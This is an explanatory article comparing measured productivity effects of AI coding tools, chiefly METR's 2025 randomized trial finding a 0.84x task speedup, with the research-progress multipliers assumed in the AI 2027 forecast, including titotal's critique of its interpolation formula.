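# Measured AI coding speedups and the research speedups assumed in AI 2027

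## What is being compared: from minutes saved on a task to the pace of a lab

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with the world's best AI models, as the company hands more and more of its research to those models. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best programmers. By the end of that year, in one of the story's two endings, it has an AI that is far better than people at every mental task. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later.

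The models help well before then. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as they would without AI, and about four times as fast by March 2027. A lab at 1.5x makes eighteen months of algorithmic progress in a calendar year, while a lab at 1.1x makes a little over thirteen. Much of the plot depends on these early figures, because faster research brings the next model sooner, and that model speeds research up again. Weakness at any stage slows this whole loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into stages: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable AI.

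The forecasters' revisions show how sensitive their dates are to the speedups they estimate. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then moved the group's dates earlier, mainly because of an estimate that one real lab was already improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

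The 1.5x speedup in AI 2027 describes the pace of a whole company's research. Studies of programmers using AI usually measure how quickly one person finishes a few hours of work, so their results usually can't be compared directly with the 1.5x.

### How a lab improves its models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that building a leading model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, makes nearly the same distinction, between implementing experiments and selecting them.

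A typical experiment starts with an idea for changing how a model learns. Someone codes the change, debugs it on a tiny training run, then trains a small model to see whether the change helps. The more promising ideas go on to larger runs, and a few end up in the company's next big model. In the month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, one big training run takes most of the lab's computing power and the teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with miniature runs in between to catch bugs. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment.

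So a team that learns to code faster has no spare chips to use. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that this power is useful only if researchers come up with experiments worth running. Anthropic reports that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power.

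A lab's models also improve partly because the lab trains and runs them on more chips. The other part comes from better algorithms, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same chips or the same capability out of fewer. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts their share at about two thirds.

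Gains from better algorithms can't be perfectly separated from gains from more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some inventions pay off only in large training runs. His example, with made-up numbers, is a network design that improves efficiency by 1.1x in a small run and by 4x in a run 100,000 times larger. Buying more chips may therefore also make a lab's algorithms more efficient.

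### From one task to the whole lab

Studies often report time saved or lost as a percentage, which is easy to misread. A speedup factor, the old time divided by the new time, is safer. If a 100-minute job takes 19% longer with AI, it takes 119 minutes, and the factor is 100/119, or 0.84x. If it takes 18% less time, it takes 82 minutes, and the factor is 1.22x. An 80% saving is 5x. The scenario's phrase for early 2026, "50% faster", means 1.5x, so the same progress takes a third less time.

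A factor still needs a label identifying the quantity it measures, because terms like "speedup" and "productivity" are used for at least six different quantities. The last column of the table below gives their values for Marta, a fictional researcher at a fictional lab.

| Quantity | What it compares | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Time for a given task without AI, divided by the time with it | 10x |
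| Coding uplift | What a programmer produces per hour of coding, with AI and without | 4x |
| Value uplift | The worth of a person's whole output, allowing for changes in which tasks the person does | 2x |
| Researcher uplift | A researcher's total effective output, coding and other work together | 2x |
| Progress multiplier | Weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that equal one week with it | just under 1.5x |
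| Overall pace of progress | How fast the lab's models improve from all causes, against a reference rate | 1.2x to 1.3x |

Marta works forty hours a week. She spends half of them coding and the other half choosing experiments, reading results, writing and sitting in meetings. In this simplified example, AI helps her only with code.

Suppose a researcher needs a script to plot last week's results, and AI cuts the work from ten hours to one. The 10x speedup on that task is real, but people tend to give AI the tasks it does well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it estimated time savings from records of its staff's work with a coding agent. METR (2026) reported factors from about 1.5x to 13x for seven people. The METR researcher who did the analysis treated these as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because the records covered only work that staff had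 done with the agent.

AI saves Marta little time on training code, because a silent error there can spoil a run and she checks the code line by line. Across all her coding hours, her speedup is 4x. This is a gain per hour, which counts of code do not measure directly because they also rise when someone spends more hours coding. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, points out that if someone's code output rises eightfold while coding grows from half of the working week to nearly all of it, the gain per hour is only about 4.2x.

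Marta's 4x speedup in coding gives a smaller speedup over her whole 40-hour week, and its size depends on which week's work is measured. Her old week's work now takes 25 hours, five for the code and twenty for everything else, which is a 1.6x speedup. But she still codes for twenty hours a week and produces four times as much code as before. Without AI, her new week's work would have taken 100 hours, which is a 2.5x speedup.

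METR (2026), in a note on how people switch tasks, shows that under simplifying assumptions the gain in value lies between the two figures. The lower figure understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of moving to work that AI has made faster. The higher one overstates it by valuing the extra code at the hours it would have taken without AI, though Marta would never have spent that long on much of it. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick. If code and the rest of her work matter equally and neither is useful without the other, as in METR's own example, the value of Marta's week doubles.

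The argument depends on the generous assumption that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. Still, people do report a gap between speed and value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question.

Researcher uplift applies the same idea to research staff and measures research output. Redwood Research defines it as how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. For Marta, that number is two. Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the staff, because extra people cannot always shorten work in which one step has to wait for another. An AI that does 90% of the work does not make a researcher ten times as productive, because the researcher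 may spend much of the day working out what to ask for.

Suppose everyone at the lab is like Marta and the lab has no more chips than before. She used to prepare one experiment a week, which was all her share of the chips could run. Now she prepares two, but her share can still run only one. She can use her extra time to pick the better of the two, find the bug before launch, design a smaller test or stop a hopeless run early, but the lab does not learn twice as much per week. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, doubling everyone's speed on unchanged chips makes algorithms improve just under 1.5 times as fast. The weights are uncertain, and others that Redwood Research finds plausible would give 1.2x to 1.6x. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly about the scenario's superhuman coder, an AI that does the best human coder's work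 on AI research tasks, 30 times faster and in many copies. They guess that it would speed up coding about 100x but algorithmic progress only about 5x.

*AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so faster typing alone raises it very little. It excludes growth in computing power. Because it compares progress with and without AI over the same period, a lab's multiplier could rise while its progress slows, if good ideas become harder to find.

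Suppose that out of every six months of improvement in the lab's models, four come from algorithms and two from more computing power, as in Redwood Research's split. In the same time, Marta and her colleagues now make almost six months' worth of algorithmic progress instead of four, while the contribution from computing power stays at two. The models then improve about 1.3 times as fast. With the even split in *AI 2027*, the speedup is closer to 1.2 times.

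### Faster than what?

Each of these factors needs a baseline, and "without AI" is hard to define. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that the leading lab cannot use AI released after 2024 to speed up its research. The lab can still run experiments on AI models and use them in fixed roles, such as generating training data. Its staff and computing power keep growing on their historical trends, and any new researchers get time to settle in.

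Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the rules look inelegant, but if the baseline used a company's actual headcount, dismissing the researchers its AI had replaced would sharply raise the company's multiplier with no change in the AI. Because the baseline lab doesn't exist, people have to infer the progress multiplier and can't measure it directly.

A speedup can also be measured against an older AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a task speedup of 1.8x. The speedup over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also sped up the work.

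The overall pace of progress is often compared with an earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. A lab could also speed up by hiring people and buying chips, so the policy also requires that AI plausibly be the cause.

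Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate and attributed 1.7x of it to AI. They warned that this did not mean employees were 1.7 times as productive, which would be a much smaller effect. By Redwood Research's numbers, researchers would have to be about 4 times as productive to raise the overall pace to 1.75x, and making them 1.7 times as productive would raise it only to about 1.2x.

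## The speedups AI 2027 assumed and where they came from

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's progress multiplier at several points up to March 2027. Most of these figures appear in the story itself, but the one for April 2025, when the scenario came out, was in a panel beside the text. Readers who quoted the panel at the time gave the figure as 1.13x.

| Date in the story | AI that OpenBrain uses | Progress multiplier | Overall pace of progress |
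|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The tools of the day | 1.13x | 1.07x |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| January 2027 | The latest Agent-1 | 2x | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | 2x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x | 2.5x |

The last column is calculated from the scenario's even split of progress between algorithms and computing power. A 4x multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half, so it raises the overall pace to 2.5x, the average of 4 and 1.

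Agent-1, the AI behind the 1.5x speedup, knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified problems very quickly, but it fails at long tasks, even simple ones, and needs careful management. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste, meaning its judgement of what to study and which experiments to run, matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal human speed. In the story, this workforce speeds up algorithmic progress by "only" 4x, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to more code.

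Lifland described the early figures as rough best guesses. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters had asked five current or former researchers at leading labs how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. Four of the answers were between about 1.05x and 1.3x, and the fifth was 2x. Lifland suspected that the answers were too high, because people underestimate how much smaller the gain in progress is than the gain in labour. One reader thought 1.05x was closer to the truth in April 2025, and another thought 2x was.

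### From a 100x coder to a 5x lab

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the superhuman coder's multiplier in much more detail, arriving at a median of 5x, a little above the story's 4x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the definition of the milestone. Using 5% of its computing power, the lab can run 30 times as many AI coders as it has researchers, and each one finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's best coder. Coding therefore speeds up by at least 30x. Having more coders raises the speedup further, as does having all of them perform at the level of the best, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on about 100x.

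If the lab kept doing the same research and coding took half of all research time, as it does for Marta, even 100x faster coding would speed up the research by slightly less than 2x. The steps that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole process, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the cap applies only while the lab keeps doing the same work. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but poor at implementing them. Even if implementation takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster, the lab can more than double its progress by running much better experiments. The logic is right, but the example fits a superhuman coder poorly, because such a coder excels at implementation and need not be any good at choosing experiments. Its value has to come from what a lab can do differently once code takes almost no time or effort to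 write.

The biggest such change in the derivation is how the lab allocates its chips. Suppose the most valuable team normally has 20% of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving it all of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while the team wrote the code for its next experiment. That speedup wouldn't justify stopping everyone else. If the code is ready almost as soon as the last experiment finishes, the team can go about five times as fast, and the lab can put all its chips behind its best project for a while. They estimate that this flexible prioritization speeds up research by 1.5x to 3x.

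AI coders also let teams get more research from the same chips. Teams can look for smaller versions of their experiments, or move towards research that needs less computing power, for another 1.2x to 2x speedup. They can also waste less computing power, for a further 1.2x to 2x, because AI coders check each experiment for bugs before launch, watch it overnight when nobody at today's labs would, and stop it once the answer is clear. Experiments can also test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, which gives another 1.1x to 1.5x. However, the AI coders are copies of one another and share the same blind spots, so the last factor is a slight slowdown, 0.8x to 1x.

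The geometric midpoints of the five ranges are 2.12, 1.55, 1.55, 1.28 and 0.89, which multiply to 5.8x. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval runs from 3.4x to 10x. Those bounds follow from the ranges if the errors in the five guesses are independent, which seems doubtful because the same two people made all five. Someone who overrates one benefit of code that takes little effort to write may well overrate the others. If every factor were at the bottom of its range, the product would be 1.9x, and at the top it would be 18x. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

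AI 2027 then lowered the 5.8x to 5x. Reasons for a higher figure included that a superhuman coder would help a little with choosing experiments and could build richer training environments, which improve a model directly. Reasons for a lower one included bottlenecks the forecast might have missed and the time people need to think and plan. The method also looked unreliable when extended to the story's next milestone, an AI that does the best human researcher's job, because it gave a speedup of 417x. AI 2027 settled on 25x for that milestone, and on 250x and 2,000x for the two after it.

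None of the five factors is a measurement. The 30x is true by definition, and the step from 30x to 100x and all the ranges are guesses. The supplement does contain small, informal surveys, but their answers went into the figures for later milestones. A Twitter poll drew 185 answers about how much faster research would go with ten times the computing power, and a similar Slack poll drew six. Eight friends of the forecasters, all of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, compared a company of top researchers with a company of median ones. For the superhuman coder, the forecasters reasoned about an imagined lab.

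One survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite gives a reason to distrust estimates built up from parts. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that every colleague had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they thought the overall pace of progress would rise by between 1.5x and 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. They also estimated the separate benefits, such as catching bugs before a run, prioritizing better and running smaller experiments. Multiplied together, those estimates averaged about 14x, nearly three times the direct estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland built their 5.8x from a very similar list of benefits.

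### Filling in the years before the superhuman coder

The 5x speedup applies once a superhuman coder exists. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that predicts when that coder will arrive, gives a path from the small speedup of 2025 to 5x.

The AI 2027 models first estimate how far away the milestone is, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the estimate is 60 months, a lab that kept to that pace would need five years. The simulation then advances one day at a time, with AI speeding up the research as the lab gets closer, so each later month of progress takes less than a calendar month.

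The starting speedup comes from Nikola Jurkovic's guess that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, with a middle value of about 1.1x. For the superhuman coder, at the end of the path, Jurkovic's median was 5.5x (80% interval 2x to 20x) and Lifland's was 8.5x (2.5x to 40x). AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4x in the story, 5x in one supplement, and either 5.5x or 8.5x in the other. These figures differ partly because the 5x is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

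Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated the speedup at an intermediate point, when a public AI system first matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR built. Jurkovic guessed that algorithmic progress would then be between 1.05 and 1.6 times as fast as in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. Extrapolating from past scores, they expected a public system to reach this level sometime in 2026. The 1.5x that the story gives OpenBrain in early 2026 is near the top of their range, although a leading lab's internal models would be somewhat ahead of the public ones.

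They also suggested that if AI made many researchers 50% more productive, limits on computing power might reduce this to a 15% gain in algorithmic progress, which is 30% of the original gain. If the same ratio held for larger gains, algorithmic progress of 1.5x would require a researcher uplift of about 2.7x. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, an uplift only slightly above 2x would be enough.

Between the start and the end, the code raises the multiplier by a constant percentage for each month of progress:

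multiplier = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^(p / P)

Here m₀ is the starting multiplier, m₁ is the superhuman coder's multiplier, P is the total distance, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and p is the distance covered so far. Computing power grows at its usual rate, so the code averages the multiplier with 1 to get the overall pace.

With Lifland's median of 8.5x and a start of 1.1x, the multiplier halfway along is 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5, or about 3.06x. The lab's overall pace at that point is the average of 3.06 and 1, or about twice the 2024 pace.

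These intermediate speedups, which come before AI can code as well as the best people, have a large effect on the forecast. With the same inputs, and ignoring any slowdown in the growth of computing power, work that would take 60 months without them takes about 31. When a reader switched them off in the published code for Lifland's version of the more detailed model, the median date for a superhuman coder moved more than two years later, from about the end of 2028 to March 2031.

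### titotal's objection and the authors' reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), an essay published by a pseudonymous blogger in June 2025, makes many objections to the timelines models. One section deals with the intermediate speedups.

titotal's test was to run the formula backwards. It measures distance in months of progress, and nothing in it singles out 2025, so a negative p should give the speedup in earlier years. With Jurkovic's inputs, the curve fell to about 0.6 in 2022. On a scale where 1 means no help from AI, this makes no sense. AI tools in 2022 may have been nearly useless to researchers, but they can hardly have cut the pace of progress by 40%. It also contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate of a gain between 3% and 30%. The trouble starts almost at once: with Lifland's inputs and a distance of 60 months, the multiplier drops below 1x less than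 three months of progress before the starting date.

titotal thought the forecasters had expected a starting value of 1.1 to make the model agree with their estimate. But the formula depends on ratios, so a starting value of 1.1 does not anchor the curve at 1 in the years before AI was useful. To pass through 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025, titotal calculated, the same curve would have to end at only 1.17x with a superhuman coder, which is hardly a speedup at all. titotal concluded that the equation was wrong and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it.

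The forecasters at first left this part of the critique unanswered. By then Lifland had already revised the model, in May, to take better account of diminishing returns. Their full answer came in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and on this point they conceded a mistake. The code did not do what Lifland had intended. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over 1x and then add the 1 back:

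multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^(p / P)

The two formulas give the same multipliers at the start and end points but different ones in between. At the halfway point, the gain is now √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, so the multiplier is 1.87x instead of 3.06x.

| Share of the distance covered | Formula in the published code | Formula Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| 25% | 1.8x | 1.3x |
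| 50% | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| 75% | 5.1x | 3.5x |
| 100% | 8.5x | 8.5x |

The intended formula is based on the intuition that each doubling of the gain is about equally hard, so going from a 10% speedup to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. The speedup it gives never falls below 1x, however far back the formula is extended, and most of the acceleration comes near the end of the path. With Lifland's inputs, 60 months of progress take about 39 calendar months under this formula instead of 31. In the forecasters' simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, the correction alone delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by about nine months.

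The forecasters also repeated titotal's backward test on the corrected formula. Before looking at the result, they collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for past AI models, including their own. With GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as the 1x baseline, the estimates averaged 1.09x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The corrected curve differed from these estimates but stayed within what the forecasters considered their range of error.

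That correction removes the contradiction titotal found, the absurd result for 2022. It is weak support for the curve, though, because the past figures are also guesses, and the forecasters acknowledged that they had no true values to test against. The claim that every doubling of the gain is equally hard is still an intuition, so titotal's complaint about thin justification still holds.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for the critique and paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount. In the LessWrong version of their reply, they reported that all the corrections and improvements together had moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. Most of those changes were unrelated to this bug.

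The bug distorted the forecast dates, but the story's multipliers look much closer to the intended formula than to the published one. If the intended formula starts at 1.13x in April 2025 and ends at 5x in March 2027, it reaches 1.5x in about March 2026 and 3x around the end of that year, close to the story's dates. The published formula would have reached 1.5x in the autumn of 2025. This does not show that the 1.5x came from the intended formula, but the figure is about what a smooth path between AI 2027's guesses for 2025 and for the superhuman coder would give.

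It also means that when the speedup reaches 1.5x depends heavily on when the superhuman coder arrives. With Lifland's median inputs, which put the superhuman coder 60 months away at the 2024 pace of progress, the intended formula reaches 1.5x about 20 months after the start, near the end of 2026. A real lab that fell short of 1.5x in early 2026 could still be on a curve of this shape, with a superhuman coder arriving later than March 2027.

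## The 2025 randomized trial that found experienced developers slowed down

AI 2027's starting figure, a progress multiplier of 1.13x in April 2025, was a rough guess. Three months later METR published a measurement of something narrower, how long real programming work takes with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. That is a task speedup of 0.84x. Both the programmers and the outside experts METR asked had expected a figure well above 1x.

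### How METR ran the trial

The 16 programmers maintain open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a Haskell compiler. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had each saved an average of 1,500 changes to the code.

Each developer listed real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked for issues that would take two hours or less where possible, and the developers forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

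On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. On the other issues, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported the time they actively spent on each issue, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour. It had considered a bonus for each finished issue but worried that this would tempt developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

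The coin flips avoid several problems with simpler comparisons. Developers could not save AI for the work it does well, because the flip determined when they could use it. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so a fast programmer or a difficult project affected both sides of the comparison. And because developers defined each issue before the flip, writing wordier code or splitting one job into three could not inflate AI's measured benefit.

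The trial still has some problems. The developers knew when they could use AI, chose the order in which they worked on issues, and could do a more thorough job when AI made the extra work easy.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 completion times:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's prediction of the time needed without AI. For issues with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. Its estimated value was 1.19.

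The equation includes the forecast because chance gave the AI group slightly longer issues, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 for the other group. In a plain comparison of average times, issues in the AI group took 34% longer. Scaling for the difference in forecasts reduces that to about 22%, and the full equation gives 19%.

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in task time, equivalent to task speedups between 0.98x and 0.72x. The interval barely excludes a speedup, and it widens somewhat under a method that accounts for chance in which 16 developers took part. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown.

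The estimate holds up under other checks. Timing the work from the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the times developers reported for the same issues. Leaving out every developer who failed to finish an assigned issue gave a slowdown of 21%.

The 19% slowdown is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In about a sixth of the AI-allowed recordings METR examined in detail, the developer never prompted a model.

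### What people believed

METR collected predictions from the developers and from two groups of outside experts. The experts had detailed information about the study and could earn money for accurate predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting the result | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting the result | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
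| Developers, before their issues | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

Experience barely changed the developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up. After weeks of work, they still thought it had made them 1.25 times as fast, about 1.5 times the measured figure. This may be because they did each issue only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI.

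The developers seem to have known which issues AI would help with more, but they overestimated how much it would help overall. Their forecasts of how long issues would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), and AI did not slow them down on the issues where they expected it to save the most time.

Another possibility is that AI made the work easier without making it faster. One developer said issues felt like less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistaken belief about speed could be the only reason.

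### Where the time went

METR's labellers went through 143 hours of screen recordings and marked what the developers were doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues discarded recordings with technical faults, rule-breaking or badly mismatched times, and analysed the remaining 74.

With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more, and one developer reported using Twitter during the longer waits. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for long issues.

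The recordings show the slowdown but don't fully explain it, so Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible causes and checked each against the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the data. They found support for five, unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six.

Four of the five supported causes concern how well the AI suited the work. The developers were already expert in their code, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked context that the maintainers had never written down. One developer compared it to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another explained that a certain line had to stay to support older versions, but the model had no access to that information. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often made major changes.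 One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand.

AI did better on work that was unfamiliar to the developer. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The measured slowdown was also greater on the kinds of task that developers rated themselves most expert in.

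The remaining cause that the evidence supports is overoptimism about AI, and the slowdown is hard to explain without something like it. Developers didn't have to use AI, so any who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped.

Becker and colleagues thought six possible causes of the slowdown were unlikely, including several obvious ones. The models were not out of date. Developers broke the rules only three times in 54 recordings of issues where METR had forbidden AI. The unfamiliar editor was not the cause either, because developers who used a similar editor under both conditions were still 24% slower with AI.

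Lack of practice with Cursor is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the study. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Counting both developers, the apparent gain for experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and Becker and colleagues caution that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about any single cause.

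METR also tested AI working alone. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff reviewed 15 solutions by hand, none was ready to go into the project. Even the code that worked lacked adequate tests, and most of it lacked proper documentation or formatting. This helps explain why developers in the trial slowed down even though models score well on coding benchmarks, which usually check only whether the code runs correctly.

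It does not fully explain the slowdown. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair the agent's work, while the original maintainers had taken about 78 minutes to do these issues from scratch, so by those numbers AI should have saved time. But the reviewers had the finished human solution in front of them when they guessed, and METR calls the guesses very rough. A maintainer has no such solution, and has to write the prompt, wait for the answer and work out what is wrong with it before starting the repairs.

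### Why earlier trials found gains

Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI and programming, all of which reported gains, ranging from 21% to 65% on various measures. Two of them show especially clearly how much the result depends on the setting.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. A randomly chosen group got GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is a 55.8% reduction in time, or a 2.26x speedup on the task. The confidence interval is very wide, from a 21% to an 89% reduction, or about 1.3x to 9x. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

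This task was close to ideal for an AI assistant. The server was small and didn't have to fit into existing code, and programmers had written many like it before, so the model had probably seen similar code in training. The work counted as finished once it passed twelve tests that participants could read in advance. They also earned more for finishing faster, from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. These conditions are very different from those of changing one part of a million-line project so that a demanding reviewer will accept it.

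The freelancers also misjudged their speedup, but they underestimated it. Those with Copilot guessed on average that it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Those without it, who had only watched a one-minute video, made the same average guess. In both trials, people who had just done the work with AI gave nearly the same answer as people who had not yet done so, which suggests that their answers reflected a general impression of AI tools more than what they had noticed about their own speed.

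Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers in their ordinary jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues got it. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (finished sets of changes submitted for review) per week.

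Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing all invited developers with all uninvited ones would therefore understate Copilot's effect on its users, so Cui and colleagues scale up the difference. If half of the invited group used the tool and the group's output rose by 10%, they would infer a 20% gain among the users.

Scaling up a small difference also scales up its statistical error. The 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Including the poor data from an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after a large layoff, lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

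| Study | People | Work | AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small web server, from scratch | Copilot, 2022 | Task speedup of 2.26x |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their normal jobs | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 1.26x as many pull requests per week |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 maintainers | 246 issues in their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude, 2025 | Task speedup of 0.84x |

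Unlike the other two figures, the 1.26x measures output per week, which a developer can raise by spending more hours on code or by submitting the same work in smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their tasks in advance. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a slightly larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture, developers' code compiled successfully less often.

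Weekly output can also understate the speedup on a task, because developers also do work other than coding. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason the gain they found is smaller than the one in the web-server experiment.

Model quality cannot explain the pattern, since the study that found a slowdown used by far the strongest models. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the engineer Goedecke praised METR for using current tools when many studies still relied on older ones. Experience is a more promising explanation. In the web-server experiment, programmers with fewer years of experience gained more from Copilot. At Microsoft, junior staff completed 40% more pull requests with it and senior staff only 7% more. The maintainers in METR's study lost the most time on the work they knew best. Each of these comparisons is statistically weak, but all three point the same way, and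 METR recruited developers at the most experienced end of the range.

### What the trial means for AI 2027

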